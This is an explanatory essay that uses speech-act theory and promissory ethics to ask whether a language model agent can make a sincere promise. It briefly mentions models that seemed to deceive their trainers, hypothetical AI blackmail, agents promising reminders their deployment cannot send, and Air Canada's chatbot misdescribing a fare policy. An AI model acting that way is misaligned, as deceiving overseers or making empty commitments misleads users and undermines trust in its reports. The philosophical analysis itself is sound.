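# What It Would Mean for a Language Model Agent's Promise to Be Sincere

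## What a promise is and what makes one sincere

A promise is an undertaking by one party, the promisor, to do something for another, the promisee. People usually make promises by speaking or writing, and doing so creates an obligation. Someone who tells a friend "I'll drive you to the airport" now owes that friend a ride. Philosophers disagree about where the obligation comes from, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts their answers into four families. On the usual view, a promise is sincere when the promisor intends to keep it.

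A language model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that other software runs in a loop with tools so that it can act as well as write. Agents now write the sentences people use to make promises, such as "I'll send the refund" to a customer or "I'll check the logs tonight" to a colleague. Whether these sentences can be promises when an agent writes them, and what would make one sincere, is partly an old question in the philosophy of language and partly a new one about how the software works.

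Suppose a user asks an agent for a reminder about a dentist's appointment, and it replies, "I'll remind you at 9 am." We can ask whether the agent made a promise or only produced a sentence that looks like one, and, if it made one, whether the promise was sincere, whether the agent could keep it, and whether it did. The agent could keep it if something in the setup was able to send a message at 9. Between people, these four questions usually have the same answer, so everyday talk doesn't separate them. With agents, the answers can easily differ. An agent with no timer or calendar cannot keep the promise, whatever went on inside it when it replied, while an agent with a reliable calendar may keep a promise that it never meant in any sense.

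### Doing things with words

The standard vocabulary for the first two questions comes from mid-twentieth-century Oxford philosophy. In *How to Do Things with Words*, J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences perform an act rather than describe something. Someone who says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" while smashing a bottle against the stem is naming the ship. Similarly, "I bet you sixpence" makes a bet, and "I promise" makes a promise. Philosophers call these speech acts, or illocutionary acts. Such utterances are neither true nor false, but they can go wrong in other ways, which Austin classified.

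Austin's scheme has six rules. There must be an accepted procedure with a conventional effect, and the people and circumstances must suit it. The participants must carry it out both correctly and completely. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts, feelings or intentions, the participants must have them, and they must behave accordingly afterwards.

Breaking any of the first four rules produces a misfire, in which the speaker does not perform the act. If a purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, the couple is not married. A speaker has not made a bet if nobody takes it up or if the race is already over. Breaking either of the last two rules produces what Austin called an abuse, in which the speaker performs the act but it is hollow. Someone who says "I congratulate you" while feeling annoyed has still congratulated the other person, and someone who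 says "I promise" without intending to keep the promise has still made one.

Austin rejected the view that the real promise is an inward act and the words merely report it. He preferred the plain saying that "our word is our bond." His example of the inward view was Hippolytus, the character in Greek tragedy who says that his tongue swore but his heart did not. Austin remarked that this view sounds morally serious but gives an excuse to bigamists and to people who don't pay their bets.

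The two kinds of abuse also differ in timing. Whether a promise is insincere depends on the speaker's intention when making it, while a later failure to perform breaks a separate rule. Honest error differs from both. Austin distinguished really intending to do something from being able to do it, and he held that a mistake does not generally make an act void, though it may excuse the speaker. An agent that mistakenly represents itself as having a reminder tool would be making this kind of error, if it can promise at all.

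A skeptic has to challenge that "if". They could argue that nobody has accepted a procedure by which software binds itself, or that software, like the purser, is the wrong sort of participant. If either argument is right, "I'll remind you at 9" misfires and the question of sincerity doesn't arise, whereas calling the agent's promise hollow concedes that it is a promise.

### Searle's conditions, applied to the reminder

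In the 1965 paper *What Is a Speech Act?*, the American philosopher John Searle proposed nine conditions that must hold when a speaker, by uttering a sentence, sincerely and without defect promises a hearer to do something. The reminder meets some of these conditions much more easily than others.

The first condition covers what any serious conversation requires. Speaker and hearer know the language, they are conscious of what they are doing, and nobody is under threat, telling a joke or acting in a play. The user and the agent share English, and the exchange is not a game. The requirement about consciousness is harder to apply to the agent. Searle treated a lack of consciousness, like deafness or laryngitis, as something that can disrupt ordinary human communication, and he did not need to say whether the condition demands inner experience or only that the speaker is awake.

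Two conditions concern content. S must express a proposition, here that the agent will remind the user at 9, and the proposition must attribute a future act to S. "I've set a reminder for 9" does not qualify, because it reports a past act and is simply true or false. Searle adds that nobody can promise that someone else will act, although one can promise to see to it that they do. This matters for software agents because a separate calendar program may well send the reminder. Strictly, the agent then promises to see to it that the program sends it.

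Searle calls the next two conditions preparatory. The first is that H would prefer that S do A and S believes this, which distinguishes a promise from a threat. A teacher who "promises" a lazy student a failing grade is giving a warning. The user asked for the reminder and so presumably wants it. The second condition is that it is not obvious to both S and H that S will do A anyway. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises his wife not to desert her in the next week, which is likely to worry her. If the user has just watched the agent schedule the reminder on a system that never fails, a promise adds little. A promise is most useful when the user cannot see whether the agent has done anything to back it up.

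The next condition is sincerity, which requires that S intends to do A. Searle did not add that S must believe A is possible, because he thought that intending to do A already includes that belief. This belief is separate from the ability condition, the presupposition that S really can do A, since an agent might believe it can do A when it can't.

Searle's essential condition for a promise is that the speaker intends the utterance to place them under an obligation to do what they say they will do. He says that Dickens's Mr Pickwick, whose landlady thinks he has proposed to her, made no promise to marry her, because he lacked this intention.

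The remaining two conditions tie the speaker's intentions to the language. First, S intends H to believe that S intends to act and to take on an obligation. S intends H to form this belief by recognizing that S intends to produce it, and to recognize that intention because T is a sentence conventionally used for this purpose. Second, the rules of the language must make T such a sentence. Searle added the part about convention because of a case he invented. An American soldier captured by Italian troops recites the one line of German he knows, from a poem about lemon trees, hoping they will take him for a German officer. He intends to produce that belief, but the line does not mean that he is a German officer.

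A user could check much of this list against the transcript and the calendar. The transcript does not settle whether S meets the sincerity condition, the essential condition or the one about recognition, which all begin with "S intends."

The conditions so far define only a sincere promise. To cover insincere promises, Searle replaced the requirement that S intends to do A with the requirement that S intends the utterance to make S responsible for intending to do A. His evidence is that "I promise to do A but I do not intend to do A" sounds absurd, because the speaker takes responsibility for an intention while denying having it. In *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of his book on speech acts, he later made the general point that a condition can be part of the very notion of an act even though a speaker can perform the act without meeting it.

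Searle's amendment lets an insincere promise count as a promise, but the speaker must still intend to become responsible, and the essential condition is unchanged. By this standard, a system with no intentions of any kind makes no promises at all, sincere or insincere. People who complain that an agent's promises must all be insincere because it intends nothing are confusing an insincere promise with the absence of a promise.

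Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, rejects the amendment and argues that a promise without the intention to perform is no promise at all. He objects that the revised condition does not let anyone tell sincere promises from insincere ones, and that Searle never explains how being responsible for an intention relates to being under an obligation. The second objection is fair, but the first fails because Searle wanted an analysis that was neutral between sincere and insincere promises. Ogleznev's conclusion would also let a swindler who never meant to repay say that no promise existed, a problem Austin had already pointed out.

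Another of Ogleznev's arguments draws on the linguist Inge Egner's work on promising in some West African cultures, including the Koma of rural Ghana. There, a guest may say "I will come to the ceremony" although both sides know that the guest will not come. The guest says this to show care for the relationship, and nobody feels bound by it. Such a polite promise works because both sides understand it. An agent's "I'll remind you" is hard to read as the same kind of courtesy when the user sets no alarm of their own, because that user has plainly taken it as a commitment.

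### Promises, predictions, plans and offers

The agent never wrote "I promise," and Searle confined his analysis to explicit promises. Its words might have been a forecast instead. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle explains the difference between a promise and a forecast with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical. If the detective had written "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he could correct the mistake by changing his list, but the shopper could not correct a mistake in what he took by changing his own.

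Searle calls this direction of fit. The words of a prediction have to match the world, and when someone makes a promise the world has to come to match the words. He writes the two as

- ⊢ ↓ B(p) for assertions and predictions: the speaker puts p forward as true, the words must fit the world, and the speaker expresses a belief;
- C ↑ I(S does A) for commissives, the speech acts that commit the speaker to a future act: the world must fit the words, and the speaker expresses an intention.

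A speaker who promises to do something expresses an intention to do it, even if they do not have that intention. If someone says they will be in touch by 9 am and they are not, "I was wrong about that" is a complete reply if they only made a prediction, but not if they made a promise.

A statement of intention is closer to a promise, because both express an intention. Kissine (2008), in *From predictions to promises*, observes that it is acceptable to say "I'll proof-read your paper for tomorrow. I can't promise, though." If the first sentence began with "I promise", the second would contradict it. So a plain "I'll do it" commits the speaker by default, but the speaker can cancel that commitment.

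On Kissine's account of the default, a speaker who announces their own future act expresses an intention to do it. People form intentions relative to a set of beliefs under which success is certain, so a hearer who trusts the speaker comes to treat the act as certain and plans around it. If the act does not happen, the hearer has to revise those plans, and will learn to avoid people who keep causing this. A cooperative speaker therefore gains a reason to do the act even if they no longer want to when the time comes. The default lapses when both sides clearly know that the hearer does not care about the act or does not believe the speaker will do it, as when someone answers a promise to return a book with "everyone knows that you're the most unreliable person in town."

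The last step, from the hearer's losses to the speaker's reason, rests on an evolutionary account of human cooperation, and it is far from clear that it applies to software. The steps about the hearer do apply, since a user who asked for a reminder cares about getting it and will probably rely on it. But if agents became notorious for never following up, then on Kissine's account "I'll remind you" from an agent would stop counting as a commitment.

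Children take years to separate these acts. Kissine cites a study in which six- and seven-year-olds drew no moral distinction between a child who had agreed to meet a friend at the swimming pool and one who had merely mentioned going there. Adults do draw it, and they also recognize offers, in which the speaker proposes to take on an obligation if the other party wants that. Assuming for the moment that an agent can perform all these acts, they differ mainly in what has gone wrong when nothing happens:

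| What the agent writes | Kind of act | If 9 am passes in silence |
|---|---|---|
| "You should get a reminder at 9." | Prediction | The agent was wrong |
| "I'm planning to remind you at 9, but I can't promise." | Statement of intention | The plan changed or failed, and the agent owed no reminder |
| "I can remind you at 9 if you like." | Offer | Nothing, unless the user accepted |
| "I'll remind you at 9," after a request | Promise | The agent owed a reminder and did not send it |

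Impossible promises are harder to fit into this scheme. Kissine discusses a speaker who believes in Satan and promises to kill him. Once someone corrects the belief, we can still accurately report that the speaker promised to kill Satan, but it would be odd to say that the speaker ought to do it. An agent with no timer seems to be in the same position when it promises a reminder. The agent did promise, but it makes little sense to insist that it should now send one.

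### Sincerity and keeping come apart

Anna promises on Monday to help a friend move house on Saturday, and she means it. On Friday someone gives her a concert ticket, and she breaks her sincere promise by going to the concert instead. Ben borrows money and promises to repay it by June, but he plans to leave town in May without repaying. In May he gets a raise, decides to stay, and pays on time, so he keeps a promise that was insincere when he made it.

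A promise is insincere if the promisor does not intend to keep it when making it, whatever happens later. Even a sincere promise is broken if the promisor does not keep it while still owing it. A release, in which someone entitled to cancel the promise does so, ends that obligation. If Anna's friend had phoned on Thursday to say that movers were coming after all, that would have been a release, and Anna could have gone to the concert without breaking her promise.

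Ben's lender learns very little about Ben's state of mind from the payment in June. Likewise, neither a reminder that arrives at 9 nor a server failure at 8:59 shows whether the agent's promise was sincere.

Some promises are only half sincere. Marsili (2016), in *Lying by promising*, describes a mechanic who promises to repair a car by next week. He intends to do his best but thinks the damage is so bad that he will almost certainly fail. In the opposite case, someone promises to do something without intending to, yet expects to end up doing it. Marsili counts both promises as insincere because, on his view, a promisor also asserts that the act will happen and so must believe it will, as well as intend to do it. In Marsili's survey experiment, native English speakers judged both kinds of promise to be lies. That is evidence about how people use the word "lie," but it leaves open whether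 intention and belief matter equally for sincerity. It still gives a reason to examine what an agent expects to do as well as what it plans.

### How a language model agent works

An agent's machinery determines what could serve as an intention and what could carry it from the evening to 9 am. At the center is the language model, a very large mathematical function that depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training and usually keep them fixed while people use the model. The evening's conversation about the dentist therefore leaves no record in the model itself, which may be serving thousands of other users with the same weights at the same time.

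The context varies, which is the text that the model receives when it produces its next output, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of tools. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Because of this process, called sampling, an agent given the same request twice may write "I'll remind you at 9" the first time and "I can't set reminders" the second.

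Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply. Users often cannot see this text, and the software may drop it from the context afterwards. When hidden reasoning states what the agent is going to do, it is a private plan. This plan seems to be the closest thing in the system to a person's unspoken intention, but we would need experiments to tell whether it guides what the agent does.

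To act, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to create a calendar entry for 9:00. The surrounding software executes the request and adds the result to the context. Memory usually works similarly: the agent saves notes to a file or database, and the software copies some of them into later contexts. Without memory, a new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones. Even within one conversation, the context has a maximum length, so the software may cut or summarize older text, and a promise can be lost.

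Finally, the model runs only when something triggers it, such as a message, a timer or an incoming email. Between triggers it computes nothing, so it cannot suddenly remember a promise as a person might. The 9 o'clock reminder can come about in two main ways. The agent can create a calendar entry in the evening, and the calendar program then sends the notification at 9 without running the model. Or a scheduler can start the model at 9 with a note in its context, and the model then writes the message. If the agent arranged neither and nothing else in the system will do so, the user has an empty commitment, which is a promise of a later act that nothing in the agent's deployment can carry out. The deployment is the model together with its instructions, tools, memory and the rules for when it runs. A model may be able to keep a promise in one deployment but not in another, and researchers can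 count how often agents promise what their deployment does not allow.

Anyone who calls the agent's promise sincere has to identify what in this machinery makes it so. One candidate is an internal representation of the future act. On this view, the promise is sincere if, while the model writes "I'll remind you," its internal activity or private plan represents sending the reminder as what it is going to do, and that representation helps produce the words. This is the candidate closest to Searle's sincerity condition, and like Austin's account, it concerns the moment of promising.

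Another candidate for sincerity is consistency between what the agent promises and what it does. Over many cases, an agent that says it will send a reminder goes on to arrange one, and does so more reliably than when it has said nothing. An observer can check this without looking inside the model. But this brings sincerity closer to keeping a promise, and the cases of Anna and Ben show that the two are different, so a single reminder at 9 would not show whether the promise was sincere.

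The third is that the commitment survives changes of context. It still affects what the agent does after the conversation has grown long, after the software has summarized the conversation, or when someone in a new session makes a request that conflicts with the commitment. People's intentions usually persist overnight without special arrangements, but an agent's would have to persist in a saved note, a calendar entry, or a tendency of the model stable enough to produce the same decision again from whatever text remains.

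## Whether a language model can promise or only speak for someone who can

Several philosophers have made arguments that imply an agent's "I'll remind you at 9" is not a promise. Most of them wrote about assertion, the act of putting something forward as true, and three wrote about apology. Some of their arguments become weaker when we apply them to promises, and others stronger.

### Having something to lose

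Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker can assert things only if the people it talks to can sanction it and its outputs have the function of describing the world. A language model fresh from its initial training continues text in likely ways, so its outputs lack that function. Further training to be correct may give them that function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even then nobody can sanction the model.

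The sanction in question is a loss of credibility. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that this requires listeners to keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss to be bad for the speaker. People do notice which chatbots are reliable, and developers use human ratings to adjust models during training, but the third requirement is a problem. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. It responds to complaints, but it would be strange to say that the complaints punish it. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for a loss of credibility to be bad for it.

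The requirement about describing has no counterpart in promising, because the world has to come to match the words of a promise. The requirement about sanctions does carry over, and it matters more there. If a friend's weather report is wrong, you trust her reports less. If she breaks a promise to you, you also have a personal complaint and can demand an explanation or compensation. A user whose reminder never came can complain too, and the agent will probably apologize, but as far as anyone can tell, the agent loses nothing by it.

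Still, a promisor may not need to have something to lose on each occasion. A dying man can promise his watch to his nephew, although he won't live to suffer any loss of reputation. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is at least the kind of being that sanctions can hurt. But Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, and adults still correct toddlers, who learn from it.

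### Knowing what the other party thinks

On Searle's account, someone who promises intends the hearer to recognize an intention. In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen argues that language models cannot have such an intention because they have no concept of a mental state. He takes no position on whether they have intentions about other things.

The argument starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that a system cannot learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. In Murcia, Spain, church records from 1600 to 1836 show that the probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. Perhaps prayer brings rain. More likely, the conditions that make up a drought lead people to pray and also tend to bring rain later. The records fit both explanations. In Pearl's notation,

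P(Rain | Prayer) > P(Rain) does not imply P(Rain | do(Prayer)) > P(Rain),

where do(Prayer) means that someone intervenes to make prayer happen, rather than observing that it happened. To choose between the explanations, a learner has to bring some causal assumptions of its own, and on Pearl's view standard language models start with none.

Tiehen then adds two premises. The first is that understanding minds, which psychologists call having a theory of mind, consists in knowing causal generalizations, such as that bodily damage causes pain or that beliefs and desires together cause action. The second is that speech acts require intentions about what hearers will believe and recognize. If all this is right, a model can utter "It is raining" but cannot assert it. Tiehen extends this conclusion to commissives, the class of speech acts that includes promises.

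For promises, the argument would reach further than he takes it. An agent that doesn't understand causes cannot tell a calendar entry that produces a reminder from one that merely tends to come before it, so it is hard to see how the agent could intend to see to it that the reminder arrives. The sincerity condition would then fail along with the conditions about recognition.

However, the premise about causes is weakest for agents, because Pearl's limit applies to learners that only observe, and developers now train agents partly by letting them act. The agent runs a command, sees an error, tries another command, and gets a reward if the task succeeds, which gives it data about interventions. This data may not be enough for the agent to understand people, but Pearl's argument no longer rules out that understanding in principle.

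Tests also provide evidence. In one story, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. On questions with six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want..."), GPT-4 scored 93% and human adults 82%. Tiehen replies that the word "belief", unlike a belief itself, can be observed, so a model can learn how such words go together in text without ever inferring a hidden cause. He adds that a system that really understood minds would constantly use this understanding to bargain, plead, threaten and lie in pursuit of its goals, and he finds the evidence of such behavior underwhelming. But he grants that regular lying or blackmail would be far more compelling than any test score, and that an experiment in which models seemed to deceive their trainers is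 relevant. His conclusion therefore depends on how agents behave, and the chatbot incidents he examines most closely date from 2023.

He also names theories of speech acts that his argument may not apply to. On expressionist theories, an utterance is an assertion because it expresses a belief, and a speaker might express a belief without having the concept of belief. An agent could similarly express an intention to send a reminder, but that would not yet explain how it becomes obligated to send one.

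### Respect and its return

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, builds an argument on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers have what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give their partner's goal in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. When a joint project depends on cooperation, one party's respect obliges the other to return it, because someone who takes the benefit without doing their share is mooching.

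Almotahari argues that a chatbot cannot assert in the strict sense of passing on knowledge by giving its word. If you walk away while someone is in the middle of a sentence, you owe them an explanation or an apology, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot does not respect us, since we would then owe it respect in return, and so it is not a cooperative speaker. Calling its attitude "quasi-respect" doesn't help, because anything that played the same role in a conversation would create the same obligation.

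This argument loses some of its force when applied to promises, even though Grice himself compared conversation to a contract. If you promise to feed a colleague's cat, she need not do anything in return. So the fact that users owe agents nothing is weaker evidence here that agents owe users nothing. Almotahari also accepts that an adult talking with a very young child can show respect without demanding it in return, because the adult is acting as a caretaker. An assistant that exists to serve its user might be in a similar position.

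Another possible explanation for the example of the closed tab is that we owe the chatbot's goal its proper weight, but that weight is zero because closing the tab doesn't hurt the chatbot. Almotahari suggests that current models lack a kind of vulnerability, since disrespect cannot make them feel small. The argument then rests on much the same claim as Butlin and Viebahn's, that the system has nothing at stake. That is plausible for current agents, but it is a claim about their welfare, and facts about conversation don't establish it.

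### Apologies contain promises

Apology is closer to promising than assertion is, because a full apology includes a commitment to do better. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz use the philosopher Nick Smith's list of twelve features of the weightiest apologies, which includes this commitment. Chatbots easily produce the words of an apology. When a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was really sorry, their trust was important to it and it wanted to help make things right.

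Magnus and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that a chatbot's apologies are at most rote, like the recording a bank plays to callers on hold. One is that chatbots feel no sorrow, but this hardly matters for promises, since a person can promise without feeling any particular emotion. Their other reasons do apply to promises.

One reason to doubt that a chatbot can apologize is that an apology is an act as well as a statement, so a chatbot with all the beliefs it needs for assertion might still lack the standing to apologize. The same is true of promising. Another reason is that chatbots may lack first-person beliefs. When you hear someone say "I am angry," you conclude that the speaker is angry, whereas a chatbot has merely picked up sentences with "I" in them from its training text. This worry is more serious for a promise, which has to be about the speaker's own later act. But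 if an agent writes "I'll add that to your calendar" and then creates the entry, its "I" is more than a copied word, because something connects it to the system that acts, though that isn't enough to show that the agent has a first-person belief.

Another reason is that many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Magnus and colleagues argue that even if a chatbot performs better after apologizing, this doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to change. Likewise, an agent that promises to send a reminder and then sends it might have sent it anyway. To find out whether the promise made a difference, we would have to compare what the agent does with and without it.

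Their most damaging observation is that chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, even when they have done nothing wrong. An agent has the same fault if it writes "I'll remind you" whenever a user asks, even without a working calendar. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness or belief, and it applies only to some deployments.

### Pretend promises and partial ones

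Fintan Mallory (2023) proposes that users of chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, like children who treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. In his account, the chatbot doesn't assert anything, but pretending that it does can be useful. Magnus and colleagues compare this to finding a patch of sky by looking up from Orion's belt, which you can do without believing in the hunter. Similarly, you can learn when a museum opens by pretending that a chatbot has told you. They argue that this fails for apologies, because you learn only about the pretense when you pretend that a chatbot is sorry.

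Make-believe could explain why people rely on an agent's promises, but it cannot give them a claim to what was promised. If a reliable agent says "I'll remind you at 9" and the user pretends this is a promise, the user learns that a message will probably arrive and can skip setting an alarm. A prediction would have been just as useful. If the message doesn't come, the user has no real complaint, because they were only pretending that the agent had promised.

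Williams and Bayne reject Mallory's view because it treats the difference between a chatbot and a calculator as a difference in how good a prop each is. They think chatbots really are closer to being speakers, and they propose a middle status, proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is doing something like asserting that she went there, even though she may have only part of the understanding and intentions that assertion requires, since on their view these capacities come gradually.

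Williams and Bayne's evidence that chatbots have some of these capacities comes partly from studies of models' internal activity. In two of Meta's LLaMA models, researchers found directions in this activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers found compact states that trigger a task, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states serve some of the functions of intentions, but a state that starts a translation now is still very different from an intention to send a message tomorrow.

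It is harder to see what a partial promise would be. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel deny that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree," and promising is one of their examples. The user either has a claim to the reminder or doesn't. But people treat young children's promises as something like partial promises. When a five-year-old promises to feed the rabbit, her parents take the promise seriously enough to scold her if she forgets, partly to teach her, but they also check that the rabbit has been fed. If agents make partial promises in this sense, users still need somebody to check that the agent has done what it promised.

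### Why promises bind

These arguments are mostly about what it takes to speak. We can also ask who could be under an obligation to keep a promise, and the four families of theories imply quite different answers.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that someone who promises exercises a normative power, the ability to change what one owes just by communicating that one is doing so. Signing a will is a legal example. He thought we have the moral power to promise because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. Someone who promises must therefore intend to take on an obligation and be the kind of being that can have one.

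In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, Murphy argues that a moral claim isn't true just because it would be good if it were. He is attacking Raz's reasoning, which someone could use to argue that agents can perhaps bind themselves, since it would be convenient if people could delegate more to them. Raz had defended his reasoning with the example of charity: if people have a duty to give, they will give, and it is good that they give. Murphy answers that people give because they believe in the duty, which they can do whether or not it exists.

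Murphy's main example is a pair of neighboring farmers, Kurt and Bert. On Sunday they agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls off the deal. Bert has made no other arrangements and is no worse off than he was that morning. If we consider only these two men, binding Kurt to the deal isn't desirable for both of them. The benefits appear only when we consider a whole society that makes and keeps promises, and Murphy thinks that people who appeal to those benefits are confusing what we owe each other with what a legislator should enact.

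Other philosophers ground the power to promise in autonomy. Gary Watson argues that it is part of our standing to decide how others may treat us. Murphy replies that we can imagine autonomous creatures who make free choices and give or refuse consent but cannot bind their future selves. If Watson is right, a language model agent would need that moral standing before it could promise, and a reliable calendar would not provide it.

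Murphy sides with David Hume, who held that promises bind because people have a useful social practice of making and keeping them. On this theory, a promisor must be someone the rules of the practice recognize. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described such rules as covering sane people who understand their position and are free from certain kinds of pressure. Those rules exclude software, but people could change them, so this theory is the most open to promises by agents. Murphy accepts that the theory cannot explain why breaking a promise wrongs the promisee in particular rather than society at large. He also holds that the rules of a good practice do not automatically become moral rules, so an agent admitted to the practice might owe a promised reminder only in the way that a club member owes dues.

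T. M. Scanlon's theory starts from expectations. His Principle F, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies when

- A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do x unless B consents to A's not doing it;
- A knows that B wants to be assured of this, acts in order to assure B, and has good reason to think this has worked;
- all of this is in the open between them, so that B knows what A believes and intends, A intends B to know it and knows that B does, and B knows that too.

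Then A must do x unless B consents otherwise or there is some special justification. Someone who asks for a reminder and gets "I'll remind you" easily meets the condition about wanting assurance. The other conditions require A to know and intend a great deal, including things about B's mind, so Tiehen's argument applies to nearly every clause.

Scanlon also has a weaker principle that covers more than promises. If you intentionally or negligently lead someone to expect something of you, and you have reason to believe they will suffer a significant loss if you don't do it, you must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Murphy illustrates this with Neil MacCormick's case of a man on a cliff who lowers a rope to someone about to be trapped by the tide. She waits for it instead of running for the path, so he has to hold on to the rope even though he never promised to. Murphy thinks negligence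 is too broad a test. If Bruce Springsteen carelessly mentions tour plans to a stranger and then changes his mind, he shouldn't have to pay for thousands of airfares. Murphy thinks the reliance must be reasonable, and that the person who caused it probably has to have been at least reckless.

Even this stricter version has consequences for agents, though the duty falls on the company running the agent. If the company knows its agent offers reminders it cannot send, and leaves it running, the company is reckless about what its users will expect, even if nobody there knows about the dentist's appointment. So a user who misses the appointment may have a fair moral complaint against the company, even if no one promised anything.

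Margaret Gilbert argues that the obligation to keep a promise comes from a joint commitment. On her account, the promisor and promisee together commit themselves to a decision that the promisor will act. Both must openly express their readiness to do so, and afterwards neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each owes it to the other to respect the decision, which explains why the promisee in particular can complain if the promisor doesn't act. An agent can produce words that express readiness, but it would also have to be a party to whom the user owes something. Almotahari's closed tab is therefore a more serious problem for agents on Gilbert's theory than on theories that allow the promisor alone to be obligated.

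Hume's theory could allow that agents can promise if people changed the practice of promising. The other theories require a being that can intend, owe or have standing, and the skeptics began by doubting that agents meet these requirements.

### Speaking for the deployer

If the agent cannot promise, perhaps somebody else promises through it. Philip Nickel (2013) describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the store for flour. The request she makes there is his. Nickel thinks that responsibility for a machine's words similarly lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and he calls it absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Green and Michel discuss a police department whose system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses what the system writes, so the fines are the department's. On this proxy view,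 when an agent on a store's website writes "I'll send the refund", the store makes the promise.

The view that a language model only speaks for someone who can promise is clearly right in some cases. Löhr rejects this view in general, but grants in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that if you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and get socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology.

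Williams and Bayne raise two objections. First, it is often unclear who a general-purpose chatbot's principal is, the person or company on whose behalf it speaks. The developer has not endorsed in advance whatever millions of users might get it to say. Second, they borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. A proxy who reads from a script is only a conduit, which seems too simple a description of a modern chatbot. A proxy who decides what to say on the principal's behalf needs understanding and intentions of its own, so all the skeptics' objections apply again.

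The dilemma is less worrying for promises than for assertions. A store needs to give its agent authority to commit the store, and even a very simple device can have that authority. The owner of a vending machine is committed to handing over a can for the right coins, although the machine understands nothing. It is still hard to say who the principal is. Suppose you run an agent on your own computer and it tells you, "I'll remind you at 9." If it speaks for whoever deployed it, you have promised yourself a reminder, and you can release yourself whenever you like. The proxy view works best when the deployer and the promisee are different parties.

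The proxy view also makes it unclear whose intention could make a promise sincere. Suppose a store's agent promises a customer a $40 refund, and no employee ever reads the conversation. On the proxy view the agent's states don't count, and no human had any intention about this refund.

A general intention can probably make a promise sincere. A manager who tells her clerks that the store will pay any refund they promise up to $50 intends to pay customers she will never meet. If the store has the same policy for its agent, and a system that makes the payments, the three o'clock promise is sincere. If the managers have decided to refuse whatever refunds the agent offers, the promise is insincere, although nobody lied to this customer. If nobody at the store has thought about it, there is no intention to keep the promise, so it is insincere by definition, but the fault looks more like carelessness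 than deceit. In all three cases, an investigator would look for the answer in the store's policies and payment records, not inside the model.

A tribunal can hold a company to its chatbot's words without deciding whether the chatbot can promise anything, as a Canadian case shows. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada, whose chatbot had said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy did not allow applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

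The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The chatbot had misdescribed a policy, which is closer to a false assertion than a broken promise, and the tribunal did not need to find that anyone had made a promise. Its reasoning resembles Scanlon's weaker principle, since the airline was liable for carelessly leading a customer to rely on it.

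### Löhr's gap

Löhr argues that the proxy view fails once assistants hold conversations and keep learning from them. He imagines a future Alexa 2.0 that, according to its manual, will make mistakes and needs about a year to adapt to its owner. Alexa promises to buy you a new Amazon product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program is working properly, but it has no access to whatever led Alexa to fail. If you ask why it failed and the technicians find no fault, they will tell you that Alexa is still learning, and Amazon sold it to you as a product that learns. Löhr therefore thinks it makes no sense to hold Amazon responsible for this promise. But Alexa does not seem capable of being responsible for anything.

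Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that comes from Andreas Matthias (2004). One of his examples is an elevator that learns from traffic in the building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor until he misses a meeting. Critics reply that such cases are just accidents, and that we shouldn't expect to find someone to blame for an accident. Löhr argues that this reply doesn't work for promises. An elevator can get stuck without anyone being responsible, but if nobody is responsible for keeping a promise, it is hard to see how a promise was made. The responsibility is also owed to the promisee, who is normally the only person who can complain if the promise is broken, whereas anyone may blame a drunk driver.

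This leads to his dilemma. We could broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or we could deny that chatbots speak at all. If we deny it, he says, we have no language to describe what they do, because we have only words like "promise," "order" and "state" for our exchanges with them.

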